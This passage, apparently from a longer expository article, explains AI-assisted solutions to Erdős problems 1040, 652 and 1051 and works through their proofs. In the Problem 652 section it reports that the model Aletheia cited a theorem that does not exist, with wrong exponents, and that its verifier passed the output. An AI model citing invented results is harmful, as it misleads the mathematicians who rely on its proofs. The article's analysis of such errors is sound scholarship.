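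Tzachristas (2026) proved this last case on 5 September in *A solution to the Erdős Problem #1040*, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to explore and write the proof. The argument starts with $\tfrac1n \log|f(z)|$, which is the average of $\log|z - z_j|$ over the roots. The region is where this average is negative. When there are many roots, one can treat them as a unit of mass spread over $F$, and the average becomes the *potential* of the mass at $z$. If some way of spreading the mass makes the potential positive everywhere except on a small area, then a polynomial with enough roots, placed in proportion to the mass, has a region not much larger than that area.

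Any bounded set $F$ with transfinite diameter $d > 0$ has an *equilibrium* distribution of mass. The potential of this distribution equals $\log d$ at almost every point of $F$ and of any holes that $F$ encloses, and it is higher everywhere else. If $d > 1$, then $\log d$ is positive, so $\mu(F) = 0$ follows immediately. If $d = 1$, the potential is zero on $F$ and its holes. The equilibrium distribution still works for a segment, because a segment has no area, but a disc needs a different distribution.

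Tzachristas therefore moved a little of the mass to push the potential above zero. The change in potential must average to zero over the equilibrium distribution, so it cannot be positive on all of $F$, but it can be positive outside a thin corridor of arbitrarily small area. The proof shows that some shift of mass produces this change, however irregular $F$ is, and that a small enough shift requires no negative mass. Outside $F$ and its holes, the potential was already positive, and after a small shift it remains positive except on a small area. Therefore $\mu(F) = 0$.

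Krishnapur and colleagues had used the same strategy of perturbing the equilibrium distribution, but their proof required a smooth boundary. Tzachristas removed that requirement. The new proof shows that suitable polynomials exist but does not give the locations of their roots or the number of roots needed.

With this proof, $\mu(F)$ is known to be zero whenever the transfinite diameter of $F$ is at least 1, so the transfinite diameter determines $\mu(F)$ in that range. When the transfinite diameter is below 1, $\mu(F)$ is always positive, but the transfinite diameter does not determine its value.

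When the transfinite diameter is exactly 1, it still does not determine how quickly the least possible area shrinks as the degree $n$ increases. For the segment from $-2$ to $2$, the least area is of order $1/n$. For the disc, Krishnapur and colleagues proved that it is at least a constant times $1/\log n$, and Pendyala (2026), in *Sharp order in Erdős's minimum-area problem for polynomial lemniscates*, found polynomials that match this rate. Halving the least area therefore requires roughly doubling the number of roots for the segment, but roughly squaring it for the disc.

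## Problem 652: how many points can have few distinct distances

Erdős posed Problem 652 in the same 1997 paper as Problem 654, and both problems use the same count. For a point $x$ in a set of $n$ points in the plane, let $R(x)$ be the number of distinct distances from $x$ to the others. Problem 652 asks how many points can have a small $R(x)$, while Problem 654 asks whether some point must have a large one. Problem 652 puts no condition on the set, so any number of points may lie on one circle or one line.

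Number the points so that

$$R(x_1) \le R(x_2) \le \dots \le R(x_n).$$

Then $R(x_k)$ is small only if at least $k$ points have few distinct distances. Erdős compared it with $\sqrt n$. He defined $\alpha_k$ as the smallest constant such that, for every large enough $n$, some set of $n$ points has $R(x_k) < \alpha_k\sqrt n$. (Strictly, $\alpha_k$ should be the infimum of such constants, since there may be no smallest one.)

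Since $R(x_{k+1})$ is never less than $R(x_k)$, the constants $\alpha_k$ cannot decrease as $k$ increases. Erdős asked whether they grow without limit. If they all stayed below 100, for example, a large enough set could contain any fixed number of points with fewer than $100\sqrt n$ distinct distances each. Aletheia proved that the constants do grow without limit by showing that $\alpha_k$ is at least a constant times $k^{1/4}$. The true rate of growth is $\sqrt k$, which follows from a theorem a student proved in 2019.

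### One, two and three centers

A single point can have just one distance to all the others, if they lie on a circle around it. So $\alpha_1 = 0$.

Two points cannot both do so well. Take any two points $p$ and $q$ of the set, and draw every circle around $p$ or $q$ that passes through another point of the set. There are $R(p)$ circles around $p$ and $R(q)$ around $q$, and each of the other $n-2$ points lies on one of each. Two circles with different centers meet at most twice, so

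$$n - 2 \le 2R(p)R(q).$$

The larger of $R(p)$ and $R(q)$ is therefore at least $\sqrt{(n-2)/2}$, or about $0.71\sqrt n$.

This bound is exact for some sets. If $p$ and $q$ are at distance 1 and each is the center of 10 circles with radii between 0.9 and 1.1, including one of radius exactly 1, then every circle around $p$ meets every circle around $q$ twice, giving 200 crossing points. Adding $p$ and $q$ gives a set of 202 points in which $p$ and $q$ each have exactly 10 distinct distances to the other points, the least that the inequality allows. More circles give larger sets of the same kind, so $\alpha_2 = 1/\sqrt2$.

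With a third center, every remaining point must lie where three circles meet, and three circles usually have no common point. According to Bloom's entry *Erdős Problem #652*, Erdős originally conjectured that $R(x_3)/\sqrt n$ tends to infinity. György Elekes disproved this by showing that, for every $k$, there are arbitrarily large sets of $n$ points containing $k$ points that each have at most a constant times $\sqrt n$ distinct distances to the other points, where the constant may depend on $k$. So every $\alpha_k$ is finite, and we can ask how fast $\alpha_k$ grows with $k$.

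Mathialagan (2019), in *On Bipartite Distinct Distances in the Plane*, gives a simplified version of Elekes's construction. The $k$ centers are $(1,0), (2,0), \dots, (k,0)$. For a whole number $s \ge k$, the other points are $(i, \sqrt j)$, where $i$ runs from 1 to $s$ and $j$ takes every whole value for which

$$s^2 + 1 \le i^2 + j \le s^2 + ks.$$

There are $ks$ choices of $j$ for each $i$, so this gives $ks^2$ points. The square of the distance from $(a,0)$ to $(i,\sqrt j)$ is

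$$(a-i)^2 + j = a^2 - 2ai + (i^2 + j),$$

which is always a whole number. Over all the centers and all the other points, these numbers stay within a range that contains fewer than $3ks$ whole numbers. So each center has fewer than $3ks$ distinct distances, even after counting those to the other centers. Since $n$ is about $ks^2$, the number $3ks$ is about $3\sqrt{kn}$, and hence $\alpha_k \le 3\sqrt k$. With $k = 3$ and $s = 100$, the set has 30,003 points, and three of them have fewer than 900 distinct distances each.

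The argument for two centers gives the same bound of $1/\sqrt2$ for any two of $k$ centers, however large $k$ is, so it does not show that $\alpha_k$ grows. A proof of growth has to use the fact that the circles around all $k$ centers pass through the same points.

### The Pach–Sharir theorem

An *incidence* is a pair consisting of a point and a curve that passes through it. A point on five circles therefore contributes five incidences. If every circle passed through every point, $m$ points and $c$ circles would have $mc$ incidences, but the geometry of circles forces the number to be much lower. János Pach and Micha Sharir proved in 1998 that it is at most

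$$A\left(m^{3/5}c^{4/5} + m + c\right),$$

where $A$ is a constant that does not depend on the points or the circles.

Their theorem covers many other kinds of curve. Suppose that any two of the curves meet at most $s$ times, and that at most $s$ of the curves pass through any given $d$ points. Then the exponents are

$$\frac{d}{2d-1} \text{ for the points} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2d-2}{2d-1} \text{ for the curves},$$

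and the constant depends only on $d$ and $s$. For circles, $d = 3$ and $s = 2$, because two circles meet at most twice and no two circles share three points. This gives $3/5$ and $4/5$. For straight lines, $d = 2$, because two points already determine a line, and both exponents are $2/3$. That case is the older Szemerédi–Trotter theorem.

### The proof

Fix $k$ and take a large set of $n$ points with $R(x_k) < \alpha_k\sqrt n$. The points $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the centers. Around each, draw every circle that passes through another point of the set. The number of circles around $x_i$ is $R(x_i)$, which is at most $R(x_k)$, so the total number of circles satisfies

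$$c < k\alpha_k\sqrt n.$$

Now count the incidences. Each of the $n-k$ points that are not centers lies on one circle around every center, and so on $k$ circles. That makes at least $(n-k)k$ incidences. By the Pach–Sharir theorem,

$$(n-k)k \le A\left(n^{3/5}c^{4/5} + n + c\right).$$

Substituting the bound on $c$ into the first term on the right gives

$$n^{3/5}\left(k\alpha_k\sqrt n\right)^{4/5} = n^{3/5 + 2/5}(k\alpha_k)^{4/5} = n\,(k\alpha_k)^{4/5}.$$

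The powers of $n$ add up to exactly 1, which matches the left side. Divide everything by $n$ and let $n$ grow while $k$ stays fixed. The left side tends to $k$, and the last term, $c/n$, tends to zero. What remains is

$$k \le A\left((k\alpha_k)^{4/5} + 1\right).$$

Once $k$ is at least $2A$, the $+1$ accounts for at most half of the left side, so $(k\alpha_k)^{4/5} \ge k/(2A)$. Raising both sides to the power $5/4$ and dividing by $k$ gives

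$$\alpha_k \ge \frac{k^{1/4}}{(2A)^{5/4}}.$$

So $\alpha_k$ grows without limit, and the answer to Erdős's question is yes. The lower bound grows slowly, doubling each time $k$ increases sixteenfold.

### A theorem that nobody could find

This is the corrected version of the proof. Aletheia's original output cited "Theorem 2.1" of "Pach–Sharir 1992" for a bound on incidences in which both exponents were $2/3$. Feng and colleagues could not find this theorem. They found the similar result from 1998, changed the exponents to $3/5$ and $4/5$, and otherwise kept Aletheia's argument.

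The citation looks plausible because Pach and Sharir did prove a theorem of this kind, and they wrote a paper together in 1992, the year that Aletheia gave. *Repeated angles in the plane and related problems* is about how often the same angle can occur among points in the plane. The exponents belong to a real theorem, but it is the one for straight lines.

For circles in general, a bound with both exponents equal to $2/3$ is false, which follows from a result that Erdős published in 1946. He showed that a square grid of $m$ points has at most a constant times $m/\sqrt{\log m}$ distinct distances. There are therefore at most a constant times $m^2/\sqrt{\log m}$ circles that are centered at one grid point and pass through another. These circles have at least $m(m-1)$ incidences with the grid, because each point lies on a circle around each of the others. The false bound would allow only a constant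 times $m^2/(\log m)^{1/3}$ incidences, which is too few for large $m$.

What happens to the answer if one uses the false bound anyway? The first term on the right becomes

$$n^{2/3}\left(k\alpha_k\sqrt n\right)^{2/3} = n\,(k\alpha_k)^{2/3}.$$

The powers of $n$ again add up to 1, and the remaining steps give $k \le A\left((k\alpha_k)^{2/3} + 1\right)$, so $\alpha_k$ is at least a constant times $k^{1/2}$ for large $k$. In both versions, if the number of circles has exponent $q$, then $\alpha_k$ grows at least as fast as $k^{1/q - 1}$. The correction raises $q$ from $2/3$ to $4/5$, which lowers the guaranteed growth from $k^{1/2}$ to $k^{1/4}$. Both rates are unbounded, so the answer is still yes.

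The corrected proof answered Erdős's question partly by luck. If he had asked whether $\alpha_k$ grows at least as fast as $\sqrt k$, the corrected proof would not have answered the question. The answer would still have been yes, so Aletheia would have reached a true conclusion from a false theorem. Aletheia's Verifier had passed the output containing the false theorem, and people found the error only when they checked the reference.

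Feng and colleagues also fixed a smaller error. Aletheia had bounded $R(x_k)$ by $(\alpha_k + \varepsilon)\sqrt n$ for an arbitrary $\varepsilon > 0$ and then let $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero, although how large $n$ must be can depend on $\varepsilon$. They used $\alpha_k$ in place of $\alpha_k + \varepsilon$. Keeping $\varepsilon = 1$ throughout would also work, because it shows that $\alpha_k + 1$, and therefore $\alpha_k$, grows without limit.

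### The GPT-5.2 Pro solution

While Feng and colleagues were writing their paper, Mehmet Mars Seven announced a separate solution by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. It appeared on Seven's website *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, which collects language models' attempts at open math problems. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, only one to two percent of the attempts in the Erdős problem database that Seven keeps with Paata Ivanisvili succeed.

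GPT-5.2 Pro also relied on a published theorem, but a more recent one. Surya Mathialagan proved it as a Caltech student during a 2019 summer research program and published it in a journal in 2021. Mathialagan showed that for a group of $k$ points and a separate group of $n$ points, where $2 \le k \le n^{1/3}$, some point in the smaller group has at least a constant times $\sqrt{kn}$ distinct distances to the points in the larger group.

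To apply this to Problem 652, let the smaller group be $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and the larger group the other $n-k$ points. For fixed $k$, the condition on sizes holds once $n is large enough. One of the $k$ points then has at least a constant times $\sqrt{k(n-k)}$ distinct distances, and $R(x_k)$ is at least as large, because $x_k$ has the most distinct distances of the $k$ points. So $\alpha_k$ is at least a constant times $\sqrt k$.

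Both arguments answer Erdős's question, but this one gives a much better bound. For $k = 10{,}000$, $k^{1/4}$ is 10 and $\sqrt k$ is 100. Elekes's construction shows that $\alpha_k \le 3\sqrt k$, so no proof can improve on $\sqrt k$ by more than a constant factor.

### Where the square root comes from

Mathialagan's proof adapts a method László Székely published in 1997. Like Aletheia's proof, it starts by drawing circles around the $k$ centers, but it then turns the circles into a network and counts how often the network's links cross. A simpler version of the argument is enough for Problem 652 because $k$ is fixed.

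Let $t = R(x_k)$, so there are at most $kt$ circles. The points of the set on each circle, excluding the centers, divide it into arcs that join neighboring points. A circle with $j$ such points has $j$ arcs. The circles around each center together pass through all $n-k$ points that are not centers, so there are about $kn$ arcs in total. Two circles meet at most twice, so the arcs cross fewer than $k^2t^2$ times.

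The *crossing lemma*, which dates from the early 1980s, gives a bound in the other direction. If a network has $v$ points and $e \ge 4v$ links, and no two links join the same pair of points, then any drawing of it in the plane has at least $e^3/(64v^2)$ crossings. Here $v$ is about $n$ and $e$ is about $kn$, so for $k \ge 5$ and large $n$,

$$k^2t^2 \ge \frac{(kn)^3}{64n^2} = \frac{k^3 n}{64}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad t \ge \tfrac18\sqrt{kn},$$

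up to an error that vanishes as $n$ grows.

The lemma does not allow two links between the same pair of points, so the proof has to remove duplicates. Two points can be neighbors on circles around two different centers only if both centers lie on the perpendicular bisector of the segment between the points. Fewer than $k^2/2$ lines pass through two or more centers. Each such line contains at most $k$ centers, and each circle around one of those centers crosses the line twice, so the line is the bisector for at most $2kt$ arcs. Deleting these arcs removes fewer than $k^3t$ in total. The proof must also delete circles with only one or two points, which removes at most another $2kt$ arcs. If $t$ is of order $\sqrt n$, both numbers are much smaller than $kn$, and if $t$ is larger, there is nothing left to prove.

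In Mathialagan's theorem, $k$ can be as large as $n^{1/3}$. For such large $k$, the estimate $k^3t$ can exceed the total number of arcs. Mathialagan therefore used the Szemerédi–Trotter theorem to bound how many lines contain many of the centers, and deleted only the links that occurred too often.

For Problem 652, the simpler argument and Elekes's construction together give

$$\tfrac18\sqrt k \le \alpha_k \le 3\sqrt k \qquad\text{for every } k \ge 2.$$

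For $k$ from 2 to 4, the lower bound is weaker than the $1/\sqrt2$ from the two-center argument.

### An immediate reduction to the literature

Feng and colleagues call the solution to Problem 652 an "immediate reduction" to existing results, meaning that the hard part of the proof is a published theorem and applying it to Erdős's question takes no substantial new idea. Aletheia had to choose the circles, count the incidences and solve an inequality. Choosing the circles is the only step that isn't routine, and Székely had already used the same circles to study distinct distances. Mathialagan's theorem makes the circles unnecessary, so one only has to choose the two groups of points.

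Feng and colleagues rate the result Level 0, "negligible novelty", in their paper on Aletheia's design. This is the lowest of five levels on their scale of mathematical significance. Bloom's site now lists the problem as proved and cites Mathialagan's theorem, which "immediately implies" the bound.

The Pach–Sharir theorem appeared a year after the paper in which Erdős asked the question, so a specialist who knew both could have answered it in 1998.

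One could also argue that Mathialagan had already solved it. The 2019 paper contains both the lower bound and Elekes's matching construction, which together determine the growth of $\alpha_k$ up to a constant factor, more than Erdős asked for or Aletheia proved. Drawing the conclusion about $\alpha_k$ from these results takes only a few lines of algebra, but Feng and colleagues found no earlier work that did so. They therefore credit Aletheia with the first known solution rather than a literature identification.

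## Problem 1051: when a fast-converging series must be irrational

Problem 1051 is a question in number theory about infinite sums. Take whole numbers $1 \le a_1 < a_2 < a_3 < \cdots$, multiply each by the next, and add up the reciprocals of the products:

$$S = \frac{1}{a_1a_2} + \frac{1}{a_2a_3} + \frac{1}{a_3a_4} + \cdots$$

This sum is always finite. The question is whether it must be irrational, meaning that it does not equal a fraction of two whole numbers, whenever

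$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} a_n^{1/2^n} > 1.$$

The left side is the *lower limit*, the smallest value that the numbers $a_n^{1/2^n}$ keep coming close to as $n$ grows. It exceeds 1 exactly when some $c > 1$ satisfies $a_n \ge c^{2^n}$ for every large enough $n$. The exponent doubles at each step, so the number of digits in $c^{2^n}$ roughly doubles too. For example, $1.1^{2^n}$ has 43 digits before the decimal point at $n = 10$ and 85 at $n = 11$.

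Erdős and the mathematician Ronald Graham asked the question in a 1980 problem book, and Erdős asked it again in 1988. They believed that this rate of growth "should be enough" (Barreto, Kang and colleagues, 2026, *Irrationality of rapidly converging series*), and the new proof shows that they were right. The proof is self-contained and uses little more than limits and a sum whose terms cancel, whereas the answer to Problem 652 relied on a published theorem for its hard part.

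### Slow growth allows rational sums

Some condition on growth is necessary. If $a_n = n$, each term splits into a difference:

$$\frac{1}{n(n+1)} = \frac1n - \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

In the sum $\left(1 - \tfrac12\right) + \left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac13\right) + \left(\tfrac13 - \tfrac14\right) + \cdots$, everything after the 1 cancels, so $S = 1$. The sum can be rational even when $a_n$ grows exponentially. If $a_n = 2^n$, the terms are $\tfrac18, \tfrac1{32}, \tfrac1{128}, \dots$, each a quarter of the one before, and they add up to $\tfrac16$. In both cases $a_n^{1/2^n}$ tends to 1, so neither sequence meets the condition.

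The sequence $a_n = 2^{2^n}$, which begins 4, 16, 256, 65,536, does meet it, since $a_n^{1/2^n}$ is always 2. The product of two neighbors is $2^{2^n} \cdot 2^{2^{n+1}} = 2^{3\cdot 2^n}$, so

$$S = 2^{-6} + 2^{-12} + 2^{-24} + 2^{-48} + \cdots$$

In binary, $S$ has a 1 in places 6, 12, 24, 48 and so on after the point, and a 0 everywhere else. The binary digits of a rational number eventually repeat the same block forever. Here the runs of zeros keep getting longer, so no block can repeat forever, and $S$ is irrational.

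That argument works only because the terms are powers of 2, but another works for many more sequences. Let $P_n = a_1a_2\cdots a_n$, and let $R_n$ be the *tail* of the series, starting with $1/(a_na_{n+1})$. The denominators of the fractions before the tail all divide $P_n$. If $S$ were a fraction $p/q$, then multiplying $S$ and those earlier fractions by $qP_n$ would give whole numbers. Subtracting the earlier fractions from $S$ leaves $R_n$, so $qP_nR_n$ would also be a whole number. Since it is positive, it would be at least 1.

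For $a_n = 2^{2^n}$, the product is $P_n = 2^{2^{n+1}-2}$ and the tail is very close to its first term, $2^{-3\cdot2^n}$. So

$$P_nR_n \approx 2^{-2^n-2}.$$

At $n = 3$ this is $2^{14} \cdot 2^{-24} = 2^{-10}$, so $q$ would have to be at least 1,024. At $n = 4$ it is $2^{-18}$, and $q$ would have to be at least 262,144. The required $q$ grows without limit, so no fraction equals $S$.

### Sylvester's sequence

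Fast growth does not always make a sum irrational. In Sylvester's sequence 2, 3, 7, 43, 1,807, …, each number is one more than the product of all the earlier ones. The values of $a_n^{1/2^n}$ tend to about 1.264, so the sequence grows fast enough for Problem 1051. Yet its plain reciprocals add up to 1:

$$\frac12 + \frac13 + \frac17 + \frac1{43} + \frac1{1807} + \cdots = 1.$$

The sums after two, three and four terms are $\tfrac56$, $\tfrac{41}{42}$ and $\tfrac{1805}{1806}$. Each partial sum falls short of 1 by exactly 1 divided by the product of the denominators of its terms. The product times the tail therefore equals 1 at every step, so the argument that ruled out every $q$ for $2^{2^n}$ does not rule out any $q$ here.

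The condition $a_n > A^{2^n}$ does not guarantee an irrational sum of reciprocals, however large the constant $A$ is. If $a_1 = m$ and $a_{n+1} = a_n^2 - a_n + 1$, the recurrence for Sylvester's sequence, the reciprocals add up to $1/(m-1)$, and a large enough $m$ keeps $a_n$ above $A^{2^n}$ for any fixed $A$. Erdős (1975), in *Some Problems and Results on the Irrationality of the Sum of Infinite Series*, described the existence of such sequences as well known. Kovač and Tao (2024), in *On several irrationality problems for Ahmes series*, constructed sequences with doubly exponential growth for which $\sum 1/a_k$ and $\sum 1/(a_k+1)$ are both rational.

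Such sums are still unusual when the growth is very regular. In *Irrationality of the Reciprocal Sum of Doubly Exponential Sequences*, Koizumi (2026) proved that Sylvester's sequence is the only one with $a_n^2/a_{n+1}$ always between $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac43$ whose reciprocals sum to 1. He also proved that for almost every real $\alpha > 1$, any sequence of whole numbers whose ratio to $\alpha^{2^n}$ tends to 1 has an irrational sum of reciprocals.

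In Problem 1051, each denominator is the product of two neighboring terms of the sequence instead of a single term, which makes the tail much smaller. For Sylvester's sequence, $P_nR_n$ is about 0.14 at $n = 3$, 0.023 at $n = 4$ and 0.00055 at $n = 5$. This product tends to zero, so the sum $\tfrac{1}{2\cdot3} + \tfrac{1}{3\cdot7} + \tfrac{1}{7\cdot43} + \cdots$, about 0.21762, is irrational.

The same happens for any sequence that grows steadily like $L^{2^n}$ with $L > 1$. The exponents in $P_n$ add up to $2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^n$, which is nearly $2 \cdot 2^n$, so $P_n$ is roughly $L^{2\cdot2^n}$. With plain reciprocals, the tail after $n$ terms starts with $1/a_{n+1}$, roughly $L^{-2\cdot2^n}$. The two exponents cancel, so finer details decide whether the sum is rational. With products of neighbors, the tail starts with $1/(a_na_{n+1})$, roughly $L^{-3\cdot2^n}$. This shrinks faster than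 $P_n$ grows, so $P_nR_n$ tends to zero.

### Growth in jumps

That comparison of exponents is a complete proof for the sequences in Problem 1051 that grow steadily. But a lower limit only stops the terms from being too small, so they can still occasionally be far larger than usual and then barely grow.

For example, let $a_n = 2^{2^n}$ for most $n$, but at infinitely many widely spaced positions $m$ let the sequence jump to $a_m = 100^{2^m}$. To keep the sequence increasing, let the next two terms be $a_m + 1$ and $a_m + 2$. The usual rule resumes at $m+3$, where $2^{2^{m+3}} = 256^{2^m}$ is larger than $a_m + 2$. The lower limit of $a_n^{1/2^n}$ is 2, so the condition holds. But at $n = m+2$ the product contains three numbers of about $100^{2^m}$, while the tail starts with a fraction of about $1/(100 \cdot 256)^{2^m}$. The product times the tail is therefore more than $39^{2^m}$ for infinitely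 many $m$, so it does not tend to zero.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1051*, a page in a library of conjectures written in Lean, records an easier case that Erdős noted in 1988. If $a_{n+1} \ge C a_n^2$ for some fixed $C > 0$, the sum is irrational. That condition applies at every step, so it rules out following $a_m$ with a term like $a_m + 1$. The hypothesis of Problem 1051 allows such terms, so a proof has to handle uneven growth. The published proof assumes that the sum is rational and shows that the growth must then be steady.

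### The proof

Let $a_1 < a_2 < \cdots$ satisfy the growth condition. The first number may be 1, but all the others are at least 2. Dropping $a_1$ takes the single fraction $1/(a_1a_2)$ out of the sum, which cannot turn a rational sum into an irrational one or the reverse. So put $b_n = a_{n+1}$. Since

$$b_n^{1/2^n} = \left(a_{n+1}^{1/2^{n+1}}\right)^2,$$

the renumbering squares the lower limit, which stays above 1. (The published proof drops a longer stretch of early terms, but one is enough.)

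Now suppose that the new sum is rational, equal to $p/q$, and let $P_n = b_1b_2\cdots b_n$ and $R_n = \sum_{k\ge n} 1/(b_kb_{k+1})$. Then

$$qP_nR_n = pP_n - q\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{P_n}{b_kb_{k+1}}.$$

Every $b_kb_{k+1}$ in this sum divides $P_n$, so the right side is a whole number. The left side is positive. Hence $qP_nR_n \ge 1$, or

$$R_n \ge \frac{1}{qP_n}.$$

So the tail of a rational sum cannot be too small. It cannot be too large either, because neighboring terms differ by at least 1:

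$$\frac{1}{b_kb_{k+1}} \le \frac{b_{k+1}-b_k}{b_kb_{k+1}} = \frac1{b_k} - \frac1{b_{k+1}}.$$

Adding these inequalities from $k = n+1$ onward makes everything on the right cancel except the first fraction, as it did for $a_n = n$. This gives $R_{n+1} \le 1/b_{n+1}$. Splitting off the first term of $R_n$ and using $b_n \ge 2$,

$$R_n = \frac{1}{b_nb_{n+1}} + R_{n+1} \le \frac{1}{2b_{n+1}} + \frac{1}{b_{n+1}} = \frac{3}{2b_{n+1}}.$$

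Comparing the two bounds on $R_n$ gives

$$b_{n+1} \le \tfrac32\,q\,P_n.$$

If the sum is a rational number $p/q$, each term is at most a fixed factor, $\tfrac32 q$, times the product of all the earlier terms. A jump from about $2^{2^m}$ to $100^{2^m}$ violates this bound once $m$ is large, because the product of the earlier terms is then far smaller than $100^{2^m}$.

Steady growth follows. Let $C = \tfrac32 q$. Multiplying the last inequality by $P_n$ gives $P_{n+1} \le CP_n^2$, and multiplying once more by $C$ gives

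$$CP_{n+1} \le (CP_n)^2.$$

Taking the $2^{n+1}$-th root of both sides,

$$(CP_{n+1})^{1/2^{n+1}} \le (CP_n)^{1/2^n}.$$

So the numbers $(CP_n)^{1/2^n}$ never increase as $n$ grows. They also never fall below 1, so they approach a limit. The factor $C^{1/2^n}$ tends to 1, and therefore $P_n^{1/2^n}$ has the same limit. Call it $L^2$. Each term is a quotient of two products, $b_n = P_n/P_{n-1}$, so

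$$b_n^{1/2^n} = \frac{P_n^{1/2^n}}{\left(P_{n-1}^{1/2^{n-1}}\right)^{1/2}} \longrightarrow \frac{L^2}{L} = L.$$

The hypothesis guarantees only that the lower limit of $b_n^{1/2^n}$ exceeds 1, but if the sum is rational, the ordinary limit $L$ exists. It equals the lower limit, so $L > 1$.

The rest is the comparison for steady growth. Choose any $D$ with $1 < D < L$. For large $k$, $b_k \ge D^{2^k}$, so $b_kb_{k+1} \ge D^{3\cdot2^k}$. The numbers $D^{-3\cdot2^k}$ shrink so fast that, for large $n$, all of them from $k = n$ onward add up to at most twice the first. Thus

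$$\frac{1}{qP_n} \le R_n \le 2D^{-3\cdot2^n}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad P_n \ge \frac{D^{3\cdot2^n}}{2q}.$$

Taking $2^n$-th roots and letting $n$ grow gives $L^2 \ge D^3$. Since $D$ can be arbitrarily close to $L$, it follows that $L^2 \ge L^3$. This is impossible for $L > 1$, so the sum is irrational.

The sequence $a_n = n$ shows how much of the argument works without fast growth. The corresponding series has a rational sum, and every step up to and including the existence of $L$ still holds. But $L = 1$, so $L^2 \ge L^3$ is true and gives no contradiction.

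The proof uses the growth condition only to guarantee that $L > 1$. This would still hold if $a_n^{1/2^n}$ exceeded some fixed $c > 1$ infinitely often, even if it also came close to 1 infinitely often, because once the limit exists, it cannot be below $c$. The proof therefore covers more sequences than Erdős and Graham asked about. Barreto and colleagues later weakened the condition much further.

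### What was already in print

Number theorists often call the idea of multiplying a tail by a common denominator *Mahler's criterion*, after Kurt Mahler, but Barreto and colleagues trace it back at least to Joseph Fourier's proof that $e$ is irrational, first printed in 1815. Fourier's series is $e = 1 + \tfrac1{1!} + \tfrac1{2!} + \tfrac1{3!} + \cdots$. Multiplying by $N!$ turns the terms up to $\tfrac1{N!}$ into integers, and the remaining terms then sum to less than $1/N$. If $e$ were $p/q$, that sum would have to be at least $1/q$, which is impossible once $N \ge q$.

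In the 1975 paper, Erdős applied the same idea to rapidly growing sequences $n_1 < n_2 < \cdots$. He proved that $\sum 1/n_k$ is irrational if $n_k^{1/2^k}$ is unbounded and $n_k$ stays above $k^{1+\varepsilon}$ for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. Taking $n_k = a_ka_{k+1}$ settles every case of Problem 1051 in which $a_n^{1/2^n}$ is unbounded. The paper also shows that $\sum 1/(2^{2^n}c_n)$ is irrational for any positive whole numbers $c_n$, and taking $c_n = 2^{2^{n+1}}$ gives the example with binary digits.

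A remark in the same paper comes much closer to a full solution. Erdős wrote that his method easily shows $\sum 1/n_k$ to be irrational if the lower limit of $n_k^{1/2^k}$ is above 1 and $n_k^{1/2^k}$ does not tend to a limit. Equivalently, if the lower limit is above 1 and the sum is rational, $n_k^{1/2^k}$ must tend to a limit. This is the main step of the proof for Problem 1051, stated for plain reciprocals. Erdős did not write out a proof, but a very similar argument works. It cannot use the cancelling sum, so the bound on the next term has an extra factor of order $k$, which is too small to affect the limit.

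With this remark in hand, Problem 1051 needs only a few more lines. Let $x_k = a_k^{1/2^k}$ and again take $n_k = a_ka_{k+1}$, so that

$$n_k^{1/2^k} = x_k\,x_{k+1}^2.$$

If the right side has no finite limit, Erdős's remark or his theorem shows that the sum is irrational. If it has a finite limit $M$, then $x_k$ also converges, because each step halves the gap between $\log x_k$ and $\tfrac13\log M$, up to an error that tends to zero. The growth is then steady, and comparing $L^2$ with $L^3$ finishes the proof. Erdős had published the main ingredient five years before he and Graham posed the question, but apparently neither noticed that it was nearly enough.

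For closely related earlier work, Feng and colleagues cite a 2016 survey by Kolouch and Novotný, *Diophantine Approximations of Infinite Series and Products*. One of the results it collects says that the infinite product

$$\left(1+\frac1{a_1}\right)\left(1+\frac1{a_2}\right)\left(1+\frac1{a_3}\right)\cdots$$

is irrational if the lower limit of $a_n^{1/2^n}$ is above 1 and strictly less than the upper limit, and the upper limit is finite. It comes from a theorem that Hančl, Kolouch and Novotný (2015) proved in *A Criterion for linear independence of infinite products*, where they credit the idea to Erdős. Requiring the lower and upper limits to differ is another way of requiring that there be no limit. Without that requirement the result would be false: Kolouch and Novotný note that for $a_n = 2^{2^n}$ the product is exactly $\tfrac43$. Both for infinite products and for sums of plain reciprocals,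 then, steady growth is where rational values can appear. The series in Problem 1051 has no such exceptions.

Barreto and colleagues add that a 2004 theorem by Jaroslav Hančl and Robert Tijdeman already settled some cases of Problem 1051. The theorem requires that $a_n$ never divide the product $a_1a_2\cdots a_{n-2}$. The ratio of this product to $a_n$ must also come arbitrarily close to zero, and the ratio of the product to $a_{n-1}a_n$ must tend to zero. Erdős and Graham's growth condition does not guarantee the divisibility condition, so the general question remained open.

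Feng and colleagues acknowledge the classical use of tails and Mahler's criterion, but do not think any earlier human argument directly inspired the solution. They may be right about how the model found it, but the 1975 remark means the step from rationality to steady growth was not a new idea.

### Four graders against one

Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's answer from the December run. Four judged it correct, allowing for minor repairs like those the other answers needed, and one marked it incorrect. They disagreed about a single deduction, which the model had justified with the words "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences imply". The four considered the fact standard enough to use without proof. The fifth found the step not rigorous enough, and the team debated it without reaching agreement.

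Feng and colleagues therefore published the proof from a later run, which they did for no other problem. They had made that run for an *ablation* on the problems with meaningfully correct answers. An ablation removes part of a system to test how much that part contributes. Both outputs are in the raw log. The published proof does not appeal to comparison theorems. The closest thing in it to a linear recurrence is the inequality $\log P_{n+1} \le 2\log P_n + \log C$, and it proves everything it derives from this inequality.

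Feng and colleagues present the published proof, like the other solutions in their paper, as a rewritten version of Aletheia's output. But they had already identified the problem as one the model could solve before the later run, so that run cannot count as a success of the December search. The search's success on this problem depends on the first output and the judgement of the four mathematicians who accepted it.

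The later output had a small error of its own. In the step where the fractions cancel, it used strict inequalities, writing "less than" where only "less than or equal to" is justified. If $b_k = 5$ and $b_{k+1} = 6$, for instance, both sides of

$$\frac{1}{b_kb_{k+1}} \le \frac1{b_k} - \frac1{b_{k+1}}$$

equal $\tfrac1{30}$. The proof never needs the strict version, and the published text has the correct sign.

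### The Lean proof

Kevin Barreto, a member of the team at the University of Cambridge, formalized the solution in Lean. This confirms that the theorem is true, but not that the December output was a valid proof, since an argument with a gap can still reach a true conclusion.

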